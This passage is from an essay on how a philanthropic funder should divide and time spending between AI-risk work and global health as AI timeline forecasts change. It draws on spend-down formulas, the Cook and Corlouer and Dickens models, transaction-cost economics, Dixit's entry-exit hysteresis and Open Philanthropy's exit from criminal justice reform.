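Wei Dai objected that some of the new problems, such as understanding consciousness well enough to settle AI welfare, may be unsolvable without a pause in AI development lasting decades. If so, people whose careers depend on having promising solutions might make it harder to build support for a pause. MacAskill answered that partial progress is still valuable and that extra time has diminishing returns. He argued that going from six months to a year is worth at least as much as going from one decade to two, and is far easier to achieve.

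Wei Dai replied that returns may *increase* at first if several problems all have to be solved. Suppose the chance of solving one problem after *x* years of delay is 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). It starts at 50%, then rises by 25 percentage points in the first decade and 12.5 in the second. If a good outcome requires solving four such problems, each independent of the others, the chance of solving them all starts at 6%, then rises by 25 points in the first decade and 27 in the second. If money works like time here, a small budget spread over all four problems might achieve very little, while a large one could achieve a lot. The equal-marginal-value rule finds the best split only when returns diminish, so it can't be trusted where they increase. The funder would have to compare whole plans instead, including one that leaves the four problems to somebody else.

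## How fast to spend when the horizon moves

So far the imaginary funder has had 100 million a year to divide. Suppose this money comes from a fund of 1 billion that receives no new donations, and the funder spends 10% of it a year. Any money left in the fund when transformative AI arrives may be useless, so a shorter timeline is a reason to spend faster, even if the split between causes stays the same.

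### The spend-down formula

The problem is easiest to solve if returns are logarithmic and unspent money becomes worthless at arrival. Write *h* for the yearly hazard, and *δ* (delta) for a discount rate that covers everything besides AI that could stop later money from doing good. Each year the funder should spend a fraction

*δ* + *h*

of whatever is left. At a discount rate of 2% and a hazard of 5%, that is 7%, or 70 million in the first year. If the hazard rises to 20%, it is 22%, or 220 million, and without investment income more than half the fund is gone after three years.

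We can see why by giving each year a weight of (1 − *δ* − *h*)^*t*, roughly the chance that money will still be useful then. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value of spending *x* in a year is that year's weight divided by *x*. The best plan makes this equal in every year, so spending is proportional to the weights. When *δ* + *h* is 22%, the weights are 1, 0.78, 0.61 and so on, and they add up to 1/0.22, or about 4.5. The first year gets 1 part in 4.5, or 22% of the fund. A year later, if AI has not arrived, the funder faces the same problem with a smaller fund and spends 22% again.

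The sum of the weights is the expected number of years, after discounting, in which the funder's money will be useful. The rule is to divide the fund by this number to get the year's spending. Investment returns don't affect the result. Saved money grows, but if the good done is logarithmic in spending, each extra dollar then does proportionally less good, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A funder that is unsure of the hazard should average the useful years, not the spending rates. At the hazards used earlier, 20% a year if timelines are short and 3% if they are long, the money has 4.5 or 20 useful years respectively. At a 25% credence in short timelines, the average is about 16 years, so the funder should spend 6.2% of its money in the first year. (Averaging the two spending rates would give 9.3%.) At a credence of 50% it should spend 8.1%, and at 75% it should spend 11.9%. METR's report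 raised the funder's credence in short timelines from 25% to 36%, which justifies spending about 7 million more in the first year. Even a small chance of a long horizon slows spending a lot, because it adds so many years in which the money could be useful.

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the formula for other values of *η*, based on the economist Frank Ramsey's work in 1928. If investments return *r* a year, the fraction to spend is

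*r* − (*r* − *δ* − *h*)/*η*.

With a return of 5% and an *η* of 0.5, the two hazards give spending rates of 9% and 39% instead of 7% and 22%. The rates are higher because, when returns to spending diminish slowly, the funder loses less by concentrating its spending in the years most likely to matter.

The same post estimates what goes into *δ*. A long-lived institution has perhaps a 0.5% chance each year of failing or drifting from its purpose, and the chance that a government seizes a philanthropist's assets is at most about 0.1%. Surveys of people in effective altruism suggest that around 10% a year stop giving or leave, so a private donor should spend considerably faster than a foundation. For AI, the post's mid-2020 sources implied a discount of 0.1% to 3% a year. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the yearly hazard reaches about 15%.

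Spending at the wrong pace can be expensive. A funder that spends 7% a year when 22% is right does as badly as if it had lost 37% of its fund at the start, and one that spends 22% when 7% is right does as badly as if it had lost 63%. Both figures assume the funder never corrects the mistake.

### The same formula for global health

The formula applies to any fund whose money has some chance each year of ceasing to be useful, so it covers a health fund as well as AI-risk work. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) makes the argument as a biologist who gives to global health and has no skills to offer in AI safety. ScienceMon would rather give now because money saved until 2040 would do little good whether superintelligence kills everyone or ends the need for help.

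*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* adds that health funders might prepare to spend everything quickly if they get advance notice of AGI. One speculative example is buying mosquito nets that are much cheaper but stop working after a year, which would be a poor purchase in ordinary times. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* compares the problem with the 2024 American election. Health and climate funders knew that Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning, but most had not planned for it and were unprepared when his administration dismantled USAID.

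ScienceMon covers two outcomes but leaves out cases in which poverty persists after AI arrives and a health fund is still useful. The hazard for health money should therefore exclude those cases.

### When money keeps its value

Suppose money has some chance of staying as useful after arrival as it was before, with only the 2% discount from then on. The expected useful years then include many after arrival, so the spending rate falls steeply.

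| Chance that money stays useful | Spend each year at a 5% hazard | Spend each year at a 20% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 22% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 11% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Certain | 2% | 2% |

At the higher hazard, a 10% chance that money stays useful after AI arrives is enough to halve the spending rate. At a 50% chance, the arrival date hardly affects the rate. Halving the hazard and adding 2% would give a rate of 12%, but that is too high because it keeps applying the hazard in years after AI has arrived harmlessly. A funder's view of what money can do after AI arrives may therefore affect its spending more than its timeline does.

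In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), an informal conversation about early research, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most philanthropic money *during* the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, rather than treat AGI as a deadline. They think money could be more useful then. Investments could have grown 10- to 100-fold, and AI workers could replace human ones, so organisations would no longer struggle to hire. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might also find extraordinary bargains. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026) also discusses how donors might spend money after superintelligence.

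In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for the grantmaker Manifund, would raise this to 30 to 50%. Counting from August 2026, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Carol N's is about 10 to 18%. In the table, MacAskill's rate fits a donor who is nearly certain that money will keep its value. Carol N's rates fit a donor who expects a 20% hazard and sees a roughly 2 to 12% chance that money will keep its value.

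Carol N's main argument against waiting is that many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so their money will grow as fast as anyone's. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of a field's funding this year. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but that will be only 1% of the funding in a field that receives $1 trillion a year. If impact is simply proportional to a donor's share of the funding, waiting reduces it fiftyfold. The $1 trillion is a guess about what people with illiquid shares will do, and donors who have promised to give may give slowly or badly. But the argument holds for smaller totals too, as long as other people's giving grows faster than the donor's own fund.

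Carol N also objects that if donors are handing hundreds of billions to AI systems to solve alignment, humans have already lost influence. In a passage a commenter quotes under the post, Mowshowitz thinks the money will come too late in any case, because by then either people will be dead or will have lost, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. Carol N traces much of this disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so he thinks money can still do a lot after the danger of extinction has passed.

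Very high investment returns can also justify waiting when money becomes worthless at arrival, but only if returns to giving diminish slowly. With an *η* of 0.5 and a hazard of 20%, the formula gives a spending rate of zero once expected investment returns exceed 44% a year. A commenter on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) expects specialised AI funds to return 50 to 100% a year, based on their record. Dickens assumes about 5% after inflation and replies that a fund's few excellent recent years are, by default, no reason to expect more, since other investors have seen the record too. Without a specific reason to think the market is wrong, the lower figure is safer to plan with.

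### Patient philanthropy

Before short timelines became common, the best-known argument about when to spend favoured waiting. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell argued that standard economic assumptions favour investing most philanthropic money in most circumstances and giving it away later. At 5% a year, a fund grows about 130-fold in a century, so a donor who cares equally about people in every century could help far more of them by waiting.

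*A simple case for patient philanthropy* applies this to global health. A gift does more good the larger it is relative to its recipients' income. If the fund earns 5% a year and their incomes grow by 2%, a small gift does 1.79 times as much good after twenty years ((1.05/1.02)^20). The yearly gain from waiting is just under 3%, so a yearly hazard of 2.9% cancels it. The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, about a 40% chance by 2050, implies an average yearly hazard of around 2.1%. Waiting is therefore slightly better than giving now on their forecast, but much worse on Kokotajlo's.

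Recipients can also invest for themselves. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion in cash to poor people who put it in an index fund that grows by 7% a year. If waiting were so valuable to them, they could save the money without a foundation's help. This is a good objection to saving on behalf of people alive today, but it is weaker when the money would go to people not yet born, since today's recipients may not save for them.

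Other funders' behaviour provides a separate reason for patience. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell models funders who support the same cause but care about the future to different degrees. In the simplest versions, the patient funder spends nothing early and the impatient one spends nothing late. If impatient funders hold most of the money, their early spending brings steep diminishing returns, so the patient funder's dollar does much more after they have run out. The patient funder's advantage from waiting grows without limit as its share of the money shrinks.

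Trammell and Carol N reach opposite conclusions largely because they expect others to spend their money at different times. The funder should save if others spend too early, but spend now if others hold AI shares they can't yet sell and can pay for the later years. The case for saving also depends on investment returns outpacing the hazard and on successors still wanting what the founder wanted.

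### The Cook and Corlouer model

Cook and Corlouer (2022) give the most detailed calculation of how fast to spend on AI-risk work, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They assume that one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence is the degree of control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws.

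The model tracks stocks of money *M*, research *R* and influence *I*. If the funder spends *x* on research and *z* on influence, the stocks change each year, at the default settings, by

*rM* − *x* − *z* for money,

*x*^0.3 − 0.03*R* for research, and

*c* × *z*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I* for influence.

Doubling research spending thus produces only 23% more new research. Existing research loses 3% of its value a year as methods change, while influence fades by 25% a year because the companies that matter change. The factor *c* falls over time because more groups compete for influence.

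Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of it. The first efforts achieve little, later ones achieve a lot, and the last ones achieve little again. Write *Q*(*t*) for that chance if AGI arrives in year *t*, and *p*(*t*) for the probability that it arrives then. The funder maximises the sum over all years of

*p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*),

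where the last factor is a 2% discount for other catastrophes. There is no neat formula for the best schedule, so Cook and Corlouer search for it numerically with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time.

The table gives the best average annual spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule does than spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence forever.

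| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

All these rates are higher than Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the community's spending rate, which was at most 3%. The numbers are less precise than they look. The text gives 6.5% for the bottom right corner in one place, and in another it puts the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at around 30%, twice the figure in the table.

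Because the curve is S-shaped, a harder problem calls for faster spending if timelines are short and can call for slower spending if they are long. With a 2030 median, there is no time to save up. With a median of 2040 or 2050, a funder still on the flat early part of the curve does better to let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part. For the same reason, a richer funder should spend a larger share each year. In the model, betting on long timelines while believing in short ones is seldom the best plan. It is best only when the present chance of success is low, steep gains are within reach in the next few decades, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays affordable or matters little.

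Cook and Corlouer also modeled a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close, after which the funder can spend part of its remaining money quickly. Spending 10% of it over six months made the result 36% better, and spending 20% over a year made it 56% better. The alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it, which they had not expected. They suspect the alarm works like a larger starting fund. These figures deserve little trust because, as a commenter noticed, they depend on the unit of money. The default exponent for research spending is 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. At $1 billion a year, the modeled research output before the alarm is 5.6 times the output after it if spending is measured in millions of dollars, but 178 times if it is measured in dollars. The schedules in the table assume no alarm, so this problem doesn't affect them.

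The model's inputs date from October 2022. More than half of the $32 billion that Cook and Corlouer attributed to effective altruism belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the next month. From that total they derived a starting fund of about $4 billion for AI risk, growing at 20% a year. With a tenth of the money, the model's result falls to 29% of its former value. The table's column headings are also out of date. A 2030 median was eight years away in 2022, so for a funder deciding now it corresponds to a median of about 2034, and no timeline in the table is as short as the November 2026 forecasts. The model covers only one cause, so it can't show whether to take the extra money from savings or from global health. It also gives no value to money left over after AGI.

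When Cook and Corlouer let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant spending rate was only 4 to 6% a year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. As in the spend-down formula, uncertainty lowers the best rate towards the one that suits long timelines. These runs used few samples, and they allowed some spending after a fire alarm, which may lower the rate.

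### Dickens's two models

Dickens had earlier built a simpler model in which a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on AI safety research, without knowing how much is enough. If there has been enough when AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder gets further value from its remaining money, with logarithmic returns. Otherwise everyone dies. If the median estimate for AGI is about 30 years away, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that, and if it is a century away, the best rate is zero for fifty years.

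Dickens's model thus gives 5% for a median of ten years, while Cook and Corlouer's gives 25 to 35% for a median of eight. The value of leftover money probably explains much of the difference. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money had no value, and the share spent each decade was much larger.

Dickens built the 2026 model to decide how fast to give away savings from a technology start-up. He assumes that money will be worthless after the singularity. If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then, to balance the compounding benefits of early gifts against the better information behind later ones. Because he doesn't know the date, he divides the fund among the possible dates according to their probability. If AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten, he spreads half the fund over five years and half over ten. He therefore gives 15% of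 the original fund a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

Dickens's method leads to slightly faster spending than dividing by expected useful years, which gives 13.3% a year for the first five years and 6.7% a year for the next five if we ignore discounting. Money given in years six to ten has a 50% chance of counting, so each of those years should get half as much as an earlier one. Under Dickens's method, each gets a third as much. If his median timeline is seven years, he should give away about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that. Dickens recommends recalculating before every donation.

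### How fast organisations can absorb money

In all these models, money turns into work immediately. A real funder that raised its spending from 70 million to 220 million overnight would soon run out of people to hire and vetted projects to fund. If the field can grow by at most half each year without waste, spending rises from 70 million to 105 million in the first year and 158 million in the second, and reaches 220 million only in the third. At an annual hazard of 20%, there is a 36% chance that AI arrives before the third year begins.

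According to *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post, new researchers need a while to find their bearings before they do useful work. Organisations may need years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists or AI companies, and money is a poor substitute for a track record. The post argues that giving too early is a much smaller mistake for existing donors than giving too late, because new donors may not be ready before the decisive period. That is right if the period comes soon. If it doesn't, spending too fast probably causes the larger loss under the spend-down formula.

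When a field grows gradually, a grant that builds an organisation this year raises the amount the field can use well in two years, so it is worth more than the work it funds directly. Carol N makes this point about small grants now, which start organisations and give grantmakers results to learn from. MacAskill agrees that such spending will often look best. He also admits that his case for waiting might fail if good philanthropy depends on learning from successive real-world attempts, which more thinking cannot speed up.

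Cook and Corlouer keep diminishing returns constant over time, but they suggest an extension in which a field that grows slowly uses money better than one that grows suddenly. Under that extension, a funder would move to faster spending over several years, and would have reason to start growing the field before being sure it wants the higher rate.

### Early labour and late labour

Labour is harder to time than money, because an unused hour of research can't be saved for later. People can only choose between direct work now and work that makes more or better labour available later. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out how the value of each depends on when it is done.

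Direct research tends to be better late, because early work on a distant danger may address the wrong risk, the wrong part of it, or a problem others would have solved anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Work that changes a movement's direction, trains people or recruits them is better early, since its benefits have longer to accumulate. Some direct research must also start early because it requires a long series of steps, though Ord is least sure how much this matters. He thought specific research in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth could have ten times as much.

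Those judgements assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If a movement grows by 20% a year, an hour of recruiting becomes equivalent to 95 hours after 25 years, but only 2.5 after five and 1.7 after three. A short timeline also makes nearsightedness less of a problem, since researchers can already study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Both changes favour direct work. Cook and Corlouer's second model shows the same shift. In it, the community either builds up its capacity or uses it on direct work. The best plan uses 5 to 10% of capacity a year on direct work with a 2030 median, and at most about 3% with later medians.

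Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that people should do some direct work for early arrival even if they think it unlikely. Many people will have the chance to prepare for AI that comes late, but only those working now can prepare for AI that comes soon. For a problem of unknown difficulty, he assumes that each doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success, so that an extra unit of work is worth most where the total will be small. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to late, is then

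(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total effort if late ÷ total effort if early).

"Early" here means within 20 years of 2015, and "late" means the following 50. The median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. So work for early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though late arrival was more than four times as likely. Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite extreme, in which the field grows exponentially and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when AI arrives. In that case, the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. That ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for *late* arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable.

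Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two results and warned that using another person's guesses could reverse the conclusion. The probabilities have changed most since then. Someone who now thinks early arrival is three times as likely as late arrival would replace the ratio of 0.22 with 3, which changes the two results to 45 and 9. The other guesses are also out of date, since far more people work on AI safety than in 2015, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of nine for the growth model to favour late arrival again. On the much later timeline of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the old ratio may still be roughly right, and recruiting and training remain strong alternatives to direct research.

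## What it costs to reverse an early bet

A funder that reallocates because of a new forecast may want to undo the change when the next forecast comes out. Its reversal cost is what it loses by moving committed resources from one cause to another. A funder that had followed Kokotajlo's forecasts as they moved earlier, later and earlier again would have started programmes, cut them and restarted them, paying for every change. When the reversal cost is high, a funder can be justified in not acting on a revision, even if it fully believes the new forecast.

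### Which losses count

A funder deciding whether to leave a cause should count only the losses it could avoid by staying. Open Philanthropy granted more than $130 million for criminal justice reform before it left that field in 2021. That money was a sunk cost, gone whether it left or stayed, so it was no reason to continue. But the grants had also built organisations and trained people who could still do good with further funding, and that future good counts as part of the marginal value of the cause.

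The loss from wind-down grants is the easiest to estimate. Grantees still do useful work with the money, so the funder loses only the extra good it would have done in its best other use. If a final grant of 10 million does 70% as much good as it would have done there, the loss is equivalent to 3 million.

The effect of losing specialised staff is harder to estimate, because some of them won't come back. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) suggests that even a short gap in funding can drive people away. It compared American biomedical laboratories that had renewed their main federal grant and got the money on time with those that had renewed but waited more than 30 days. In laboratories with only one such grant, the delay raised the probability that a worker was no longer employed in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The effect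 lasted at least five years. About half of the people who dropped out seem to have left the country, and 87% published less than before. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones.

In laboratories with several federal grants, a funding delay had no measurable effect on anyone's employment. A funder's exit should therefore do much less harm to a grantee that has other supporters. Most of the people who left were graduate students and postdocs, while faculty, who had longer contracts, mostly stayed. Young fields such as AI safety and wild animal welfare probably resemble the laboratories with fewer grants more than those with several, though people who leave these fields may find it easier to return.

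The loss of a whole field matters to the funder mainly if it may want the field back. A simple estimate is

chance of returning × cost of rebuilding.

If a funder sees a 10% chance that it will later need to rebuild a network of malaria researchers, and rebuilding would cost 20 million, it should add 2 million to the cost of leaving. It should also count any good the field would have done with other people's money. According to the Center for Effective Philanthropy, grantees can lose matching funds they had secured with the departing funder's grant. Grantmakers In Health warns that a badly managed exit can leave a field worse off than before funders arrived.

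Lost trust makes later grants less effective. An organisation that has seen a funder leave abruptly may hold larger reserves, refuse to hire on a one-year grant, or avoid the funder's next new cause. Kibbe (2017), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, cites an earlier finding that foundations commonly leave fields with little notice and unclear reasons, so grantees have reason to be cautious. A funder could estimate this effect by asking grantees how much longer a commitment they would now want before hiring. The MacArthur Foundation's checklist for planning exits would help a funder estimate the total losses from reversing a bet. Staff use it to identify grants to a field's central institutions and grants that have run for ten years or more, set out final spending year by year, and assess the risks to partners, grantees, the field and the foundation's own reputation.

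A failed public forecast damages a funder's credibility whether or not the funder moves its money, so only the extra damage from changing course counts as a cost of reversal. Changing course could even reduce the damage, since people may think worse of a funder that keeps acting on a failed forecast.

### The no-change band

Some costs are the same however much money moves, such as a board's review of its strategy or the closure of an office. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Rebalancing with Transaction Costs* (Dybvig, 2005) shows that an investor facing a single fixed cost should either do nothing or move all the way to the ideal portfolio, because stopping halfway incurs the same cost. The range in which doing nothing is best corresponds to a funder's no-change band, the range of beliefs within which moving resources costs more than it gains.

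The imaginary funder's band is easy to calculate if returns are logarithmic. With a credence *p* in short timelines, the value of a year's spending is

(2 + 4*p*) × ln(AI-risk spending) + 4 × ln(health spending).

When the credence rises from 25% to 50%, the best split changes from about 43 million for AI-risk work and 57 million for health to 50 million each. Switching to the new split raises the AI term by 4 × ln(50/42.9), or 0.62, and lowers the health term by 4 × ln(57.1/50), or 0.53. Keeping the old split therefore loses about 0.08 units of value a year, the same loss as cutting the budget by 1 million. If the credence had risen to 75%, keeping the old split would lose about 0.29 units a year.

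Suppose any change of split causes a one-time loss of 0.2 units, as much as losing 2.5 million from one year's budget. The move to 75% makes up for this loss within the first year. The move to 50% takes 2.4 years, so a funder that sets its budget annually should make it only if it expects the new split to stay in place for about three years. After the funder allowed for noise, METR's report raised its credence to only 36%. Ignoring that revision loses less than 0.02 units a year, so acting on it would take about 12 years to make up for the loss from switching.

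| Expected life of the new split | Credences at which the funder should keep its old split |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% to 65% |
| 3 years | 5% to 47% |
| 10 years | 14% to 37% |

These bands assume that the new split starts at once. If the funder gives its grantees a year's notice, it gains nothing in that year and needs another year to recover the cost.

Cutting the moving cost narrows the band less than proportionally. At an expected life of three years, reducing it by nine tenths, to 0.02 units, leaves a band from 19% to 32%, about a third as wide as before. The loss from a wrong split grows roughly with the square of the error, so even a small moving cost outweighs the loss from a small error. *Asset prices and trading volume under fixed transactions costs* (Lo, Mamaysky and Wang, 2004) likewise found that investors' no-trade regions can be large even when fixed costs are small.

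Three events could end the benefit of the new split. A funder can't expect its own credence to drift back, but a large revision in either direction may soon make it worth moving again. Transformative AI may arrive, or other funders may fill the gap. If the combined chance of these events is more than 41% a year, the move to 50% isn't worth its cost. A very short timeline makes AI-risk work more valuable, but it also gives the funder less time to recover the cost of moving.

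Overestimating how long a split will last can be expensive. Suppose the funder's credence goes from 25% to 50%, back to 25%, and up to 50% again, staying a year at each new level. If the funder expects each revision to last three years, it will reallocate three times and pay 0.6 units but gain only about 0.24, so it would have done better to keep its original split.

### When larger or faster moves cost more

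Other costs rise with the amount of money moved. If the funder takes 2 million a year from a health programme instead of 1 million, twice as many people may lose their jobs. When costs rise this way, the funder should move only enough money to reach the nearest edge of the no-change band. Each additional million costs the same to move but brings less benefit than the one before, so moving more eventually stops being worthwhile.

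Davis and Norman (1990) studied an investor who splits money between stocks and a bank account and pays a fixed percentage of any amount moved between them. They proved that the best policy is not to trade while the share in stocks stays within a certain range. According to *Optimal consumption and investment under transaction costs* (2016), an investor who starts outside the range should move immediately to its nearest edge, then trade only enough to stay within it. Constantinides (2005), in *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs*, adds that investors can cope with large trading costs by trading far less often and in smaller amounts. They lose little by doing this because their welfare barely depends on holding exactly the right proportions.

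Suppose the imaginary funder loses 0.03 units for each million it moves, as if nearly 0.4 million of it were wasted. If the new split will last three years, the funder should keep its old split at any credence between 14% and 36%. At 50%, it should raise AI-risk spending from 42.9 million to 46.9 million, whereas 50 million would be best without the loss from moving money. At 75%, it should raise spending to 52.8 million instead of 55.6 million.

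Dybvig points out that the band comes out too wide if a funder checks only whether it is worth moving all the way to the ideal split, and stays put if it isn't. With these numbers, a funder using that test would do nothing until its credence reached 47%, even though a partial move is worthwhile from 36% upwards.

Speed can also be expensive. A health programme that shrinks by a tenth each year can lose staff through ordinary departures, and a growing AI programme can choose its new staff carefully, while a sudden change forces both to act in a hurry. Gârleanu and Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, solve an investor's version of this problem, in which doubling the size of a trade quadruples its cost. There is no band. Each period, the investor closes the same fraction of the gap between the current portfolio and an "aim":

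new position = old position + *k* × (aim − old position).

The fraction of the gap that the funder closes each year, *k*, is larger when leaving the gap open does more harm and smaller when trading costs more. Suppose closing the whole gap within a year costs four times as much as leaving it open for a year. With no discounting, *k* is 39%. At a credence of 50%, the gap is 7.1 million, so the funder moves 2.8 million in the first year and 1.7 million in the second. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the benefits end, *k* falls to 31%.

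The investor aims for an average of today's best position and the best positions it expects later, so signals that fade quickly have less influence. If a signal loses a fraction *φ* (phi) of its strength each period, the investor divides its strength by 1 + *cφ*, where *c* rises with trading costs. In the funder's undiscounted case, *c* is about 1.56. If the funder expects half the reason for extra AI-risk spending to disappear each year, it should aim to move 4 million instead of 7.1 million, and start with 1.6 million.

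Gârleanu and Pedersen tested their rule on 15 commodity futures from 1996 to 2009, using signals with half-lives of 2.4, 206 and 700 days. After trading costs, it earned about 20% more return per unit of risk than the best rule that looked only one period ahead. They estimated the signals' strength from the same data, so the test shows the benefit of favouring long-lived signals but not how much an investor could have earned at the time.

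The funder should apply this discount only to things it expects to fade. A temporary shortage of money for AI evaluations will ease if other donors step in, and an opening to influence a law closes after the vote. But the funder has no reason to expect a rise in its own credence to reverse. If it has already allowed for noise in METR's report, also treating the revision as short-lived would count the same doubt twice.

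A forecast's usefulness to a slow-moving funder therefore depends on more than its accuracy. *Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals* (Smerlak, 2026) shows that signals with equal immediate predictive power are worth the same to an investor who trades for free, but can differ in value when trading is costly. Even a very accurate forecast of the next three months of AI progress may have little effect on a budget that takes three years to change.

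Partial adjustment also means the split reflects old beliefs. With a *k* of 39%, the current aim gets 39% of the weight, the previous year's gets 24%, and the one before that gets 15%. When forecasts move back and forth, the funder's spending follows an average of them and avoids most of the swings.

Most funders face all three kinds of cost. *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015) combines the second and third, and reports that no exact solution was known. In its approximate solution, the investor doesn't trade within a certain zone. Outside that zone, the investor trades at a limited speed that depends on the distance from the zone's edge. For a funder, this would mean ignoring small revisions and phasing in large ones. If every change also needs a full strategy review, the funder would do better to make fewer, larger changes.

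### Why it takes more to enter than to stay

The funder also has to decide whether to start or close whole programmes. Firms face a similar choice. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) considers a firm that can pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm should enter only when the price exceeds its running costs plus the interest on the cost of entry. It should leave only when the price falls below its running costs minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between those two prices, the firm should stay as it is, whether in the market or out of it. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis, and Dixit found that it was significant even when the costs of entry and exit were small.

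An AI-risk programme small enough for diminishing returns not to matter can show how this works for beliefs. For each unit of spending, it does 4*p* − 2 units more good a year than health spending does, where *p* is the funder's credence, so the two are equal at 50%. Suppose that starting the programme costs 2 units, closing it costs 1, and each year's results count 10% less than the previous year's. A permanent gain is then worth ten times its yearly amount. If the credence will never change again, the funder should start the programme if the credence is above 55% and close an existing one if it is below 47.5%.

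Next suppose that the credence will rise or fall once, a year from now, with equal probability, and then stay where it is.

| Size of the coming revision | Start the programme above | Close it below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 47.5% |
| 10 percentage points | 63% | 39% |
| 20 percentage points | 71% | 31% |

A funder at 60% that expects a revision of 10 points has a reason to wait. If it starts now and its credence falls to 50%, it will have paid 2 units for a programme that does no more good than health work. Waiting a year gives up a gain of 0.4 units but lets the funder avoid that mistake. A funder that already runs the programme at 45% has a similar reason not to close it, because a rise to 55% would make it worth keeping. Larger revisions widen the gap because waiting can then prevent bigger mistakes, while the gain given up by waiting a year stays the same. If revisions came every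 year, the gap would probably be even wider, since a funder that closed the programme might later have to pay to restart it.

Two funders with the same 50% credence can therefore both be right when one keeps its AI programme and the other declines to start one. The first may appear to be honouring a sunk cost when it is actually avoiding the expense of closing the programme and reopening it later. A funder can tell these reasons apart by asking whether it would still continue if closing and reopening cost nothing. If it would continue only because of what it has already spent, it should stop.

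Dixit's result doesn't hold for every kind of project. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models research whose success is unpredictable. The threshold for starting is again high, but a firm may abandon the research quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while expected profits are still positive. Speculative AI-safety research may therefore not deserve the same patience from a funder as an established programme.

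### What happened when funders left

Past exits by large funders show what leaving a cause involves, though none of the cases here was a response to AI timelines. Open Philanthropy turned its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, in November 2021. According to Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, it did so mainly because GiveWell's top charities offered a more cost-effective way to spend large sums than programmes for people in rich countries.

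Open Philanthropy gave Just Impact about $50 million to cover 3.5 years, or around $14 million a year, about two thirds of what its criminal justice programme had granted in an average year. It had discussed a different structure internally for more than a year, and it left open the possibility of further support. The programme's two leaders moved to the new organisation. Five other donors committed an initial $39 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With More Donors on Board* (2021). If a dollar for criminal justice did half as much good as a dollar for global health, Open Philanthropy gave up as much good by making the exit grant as $25 million in global health grants would have done. Part of that loss helped sustain a team that other donors were willing to support.

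Open Philanthropy left criminal justice reform two years after publishing its view that global health charities were more cost-effective. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* lists seven large grants, worth nearly $34 million, to criminal justice groups in the months after that publication. A funder inside Dixit's gap might well behave this way, continuing a programme it would no longer start. But the same review notes that spending in other areas also rose in 2019, and large organisations are often slow, so the delay is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

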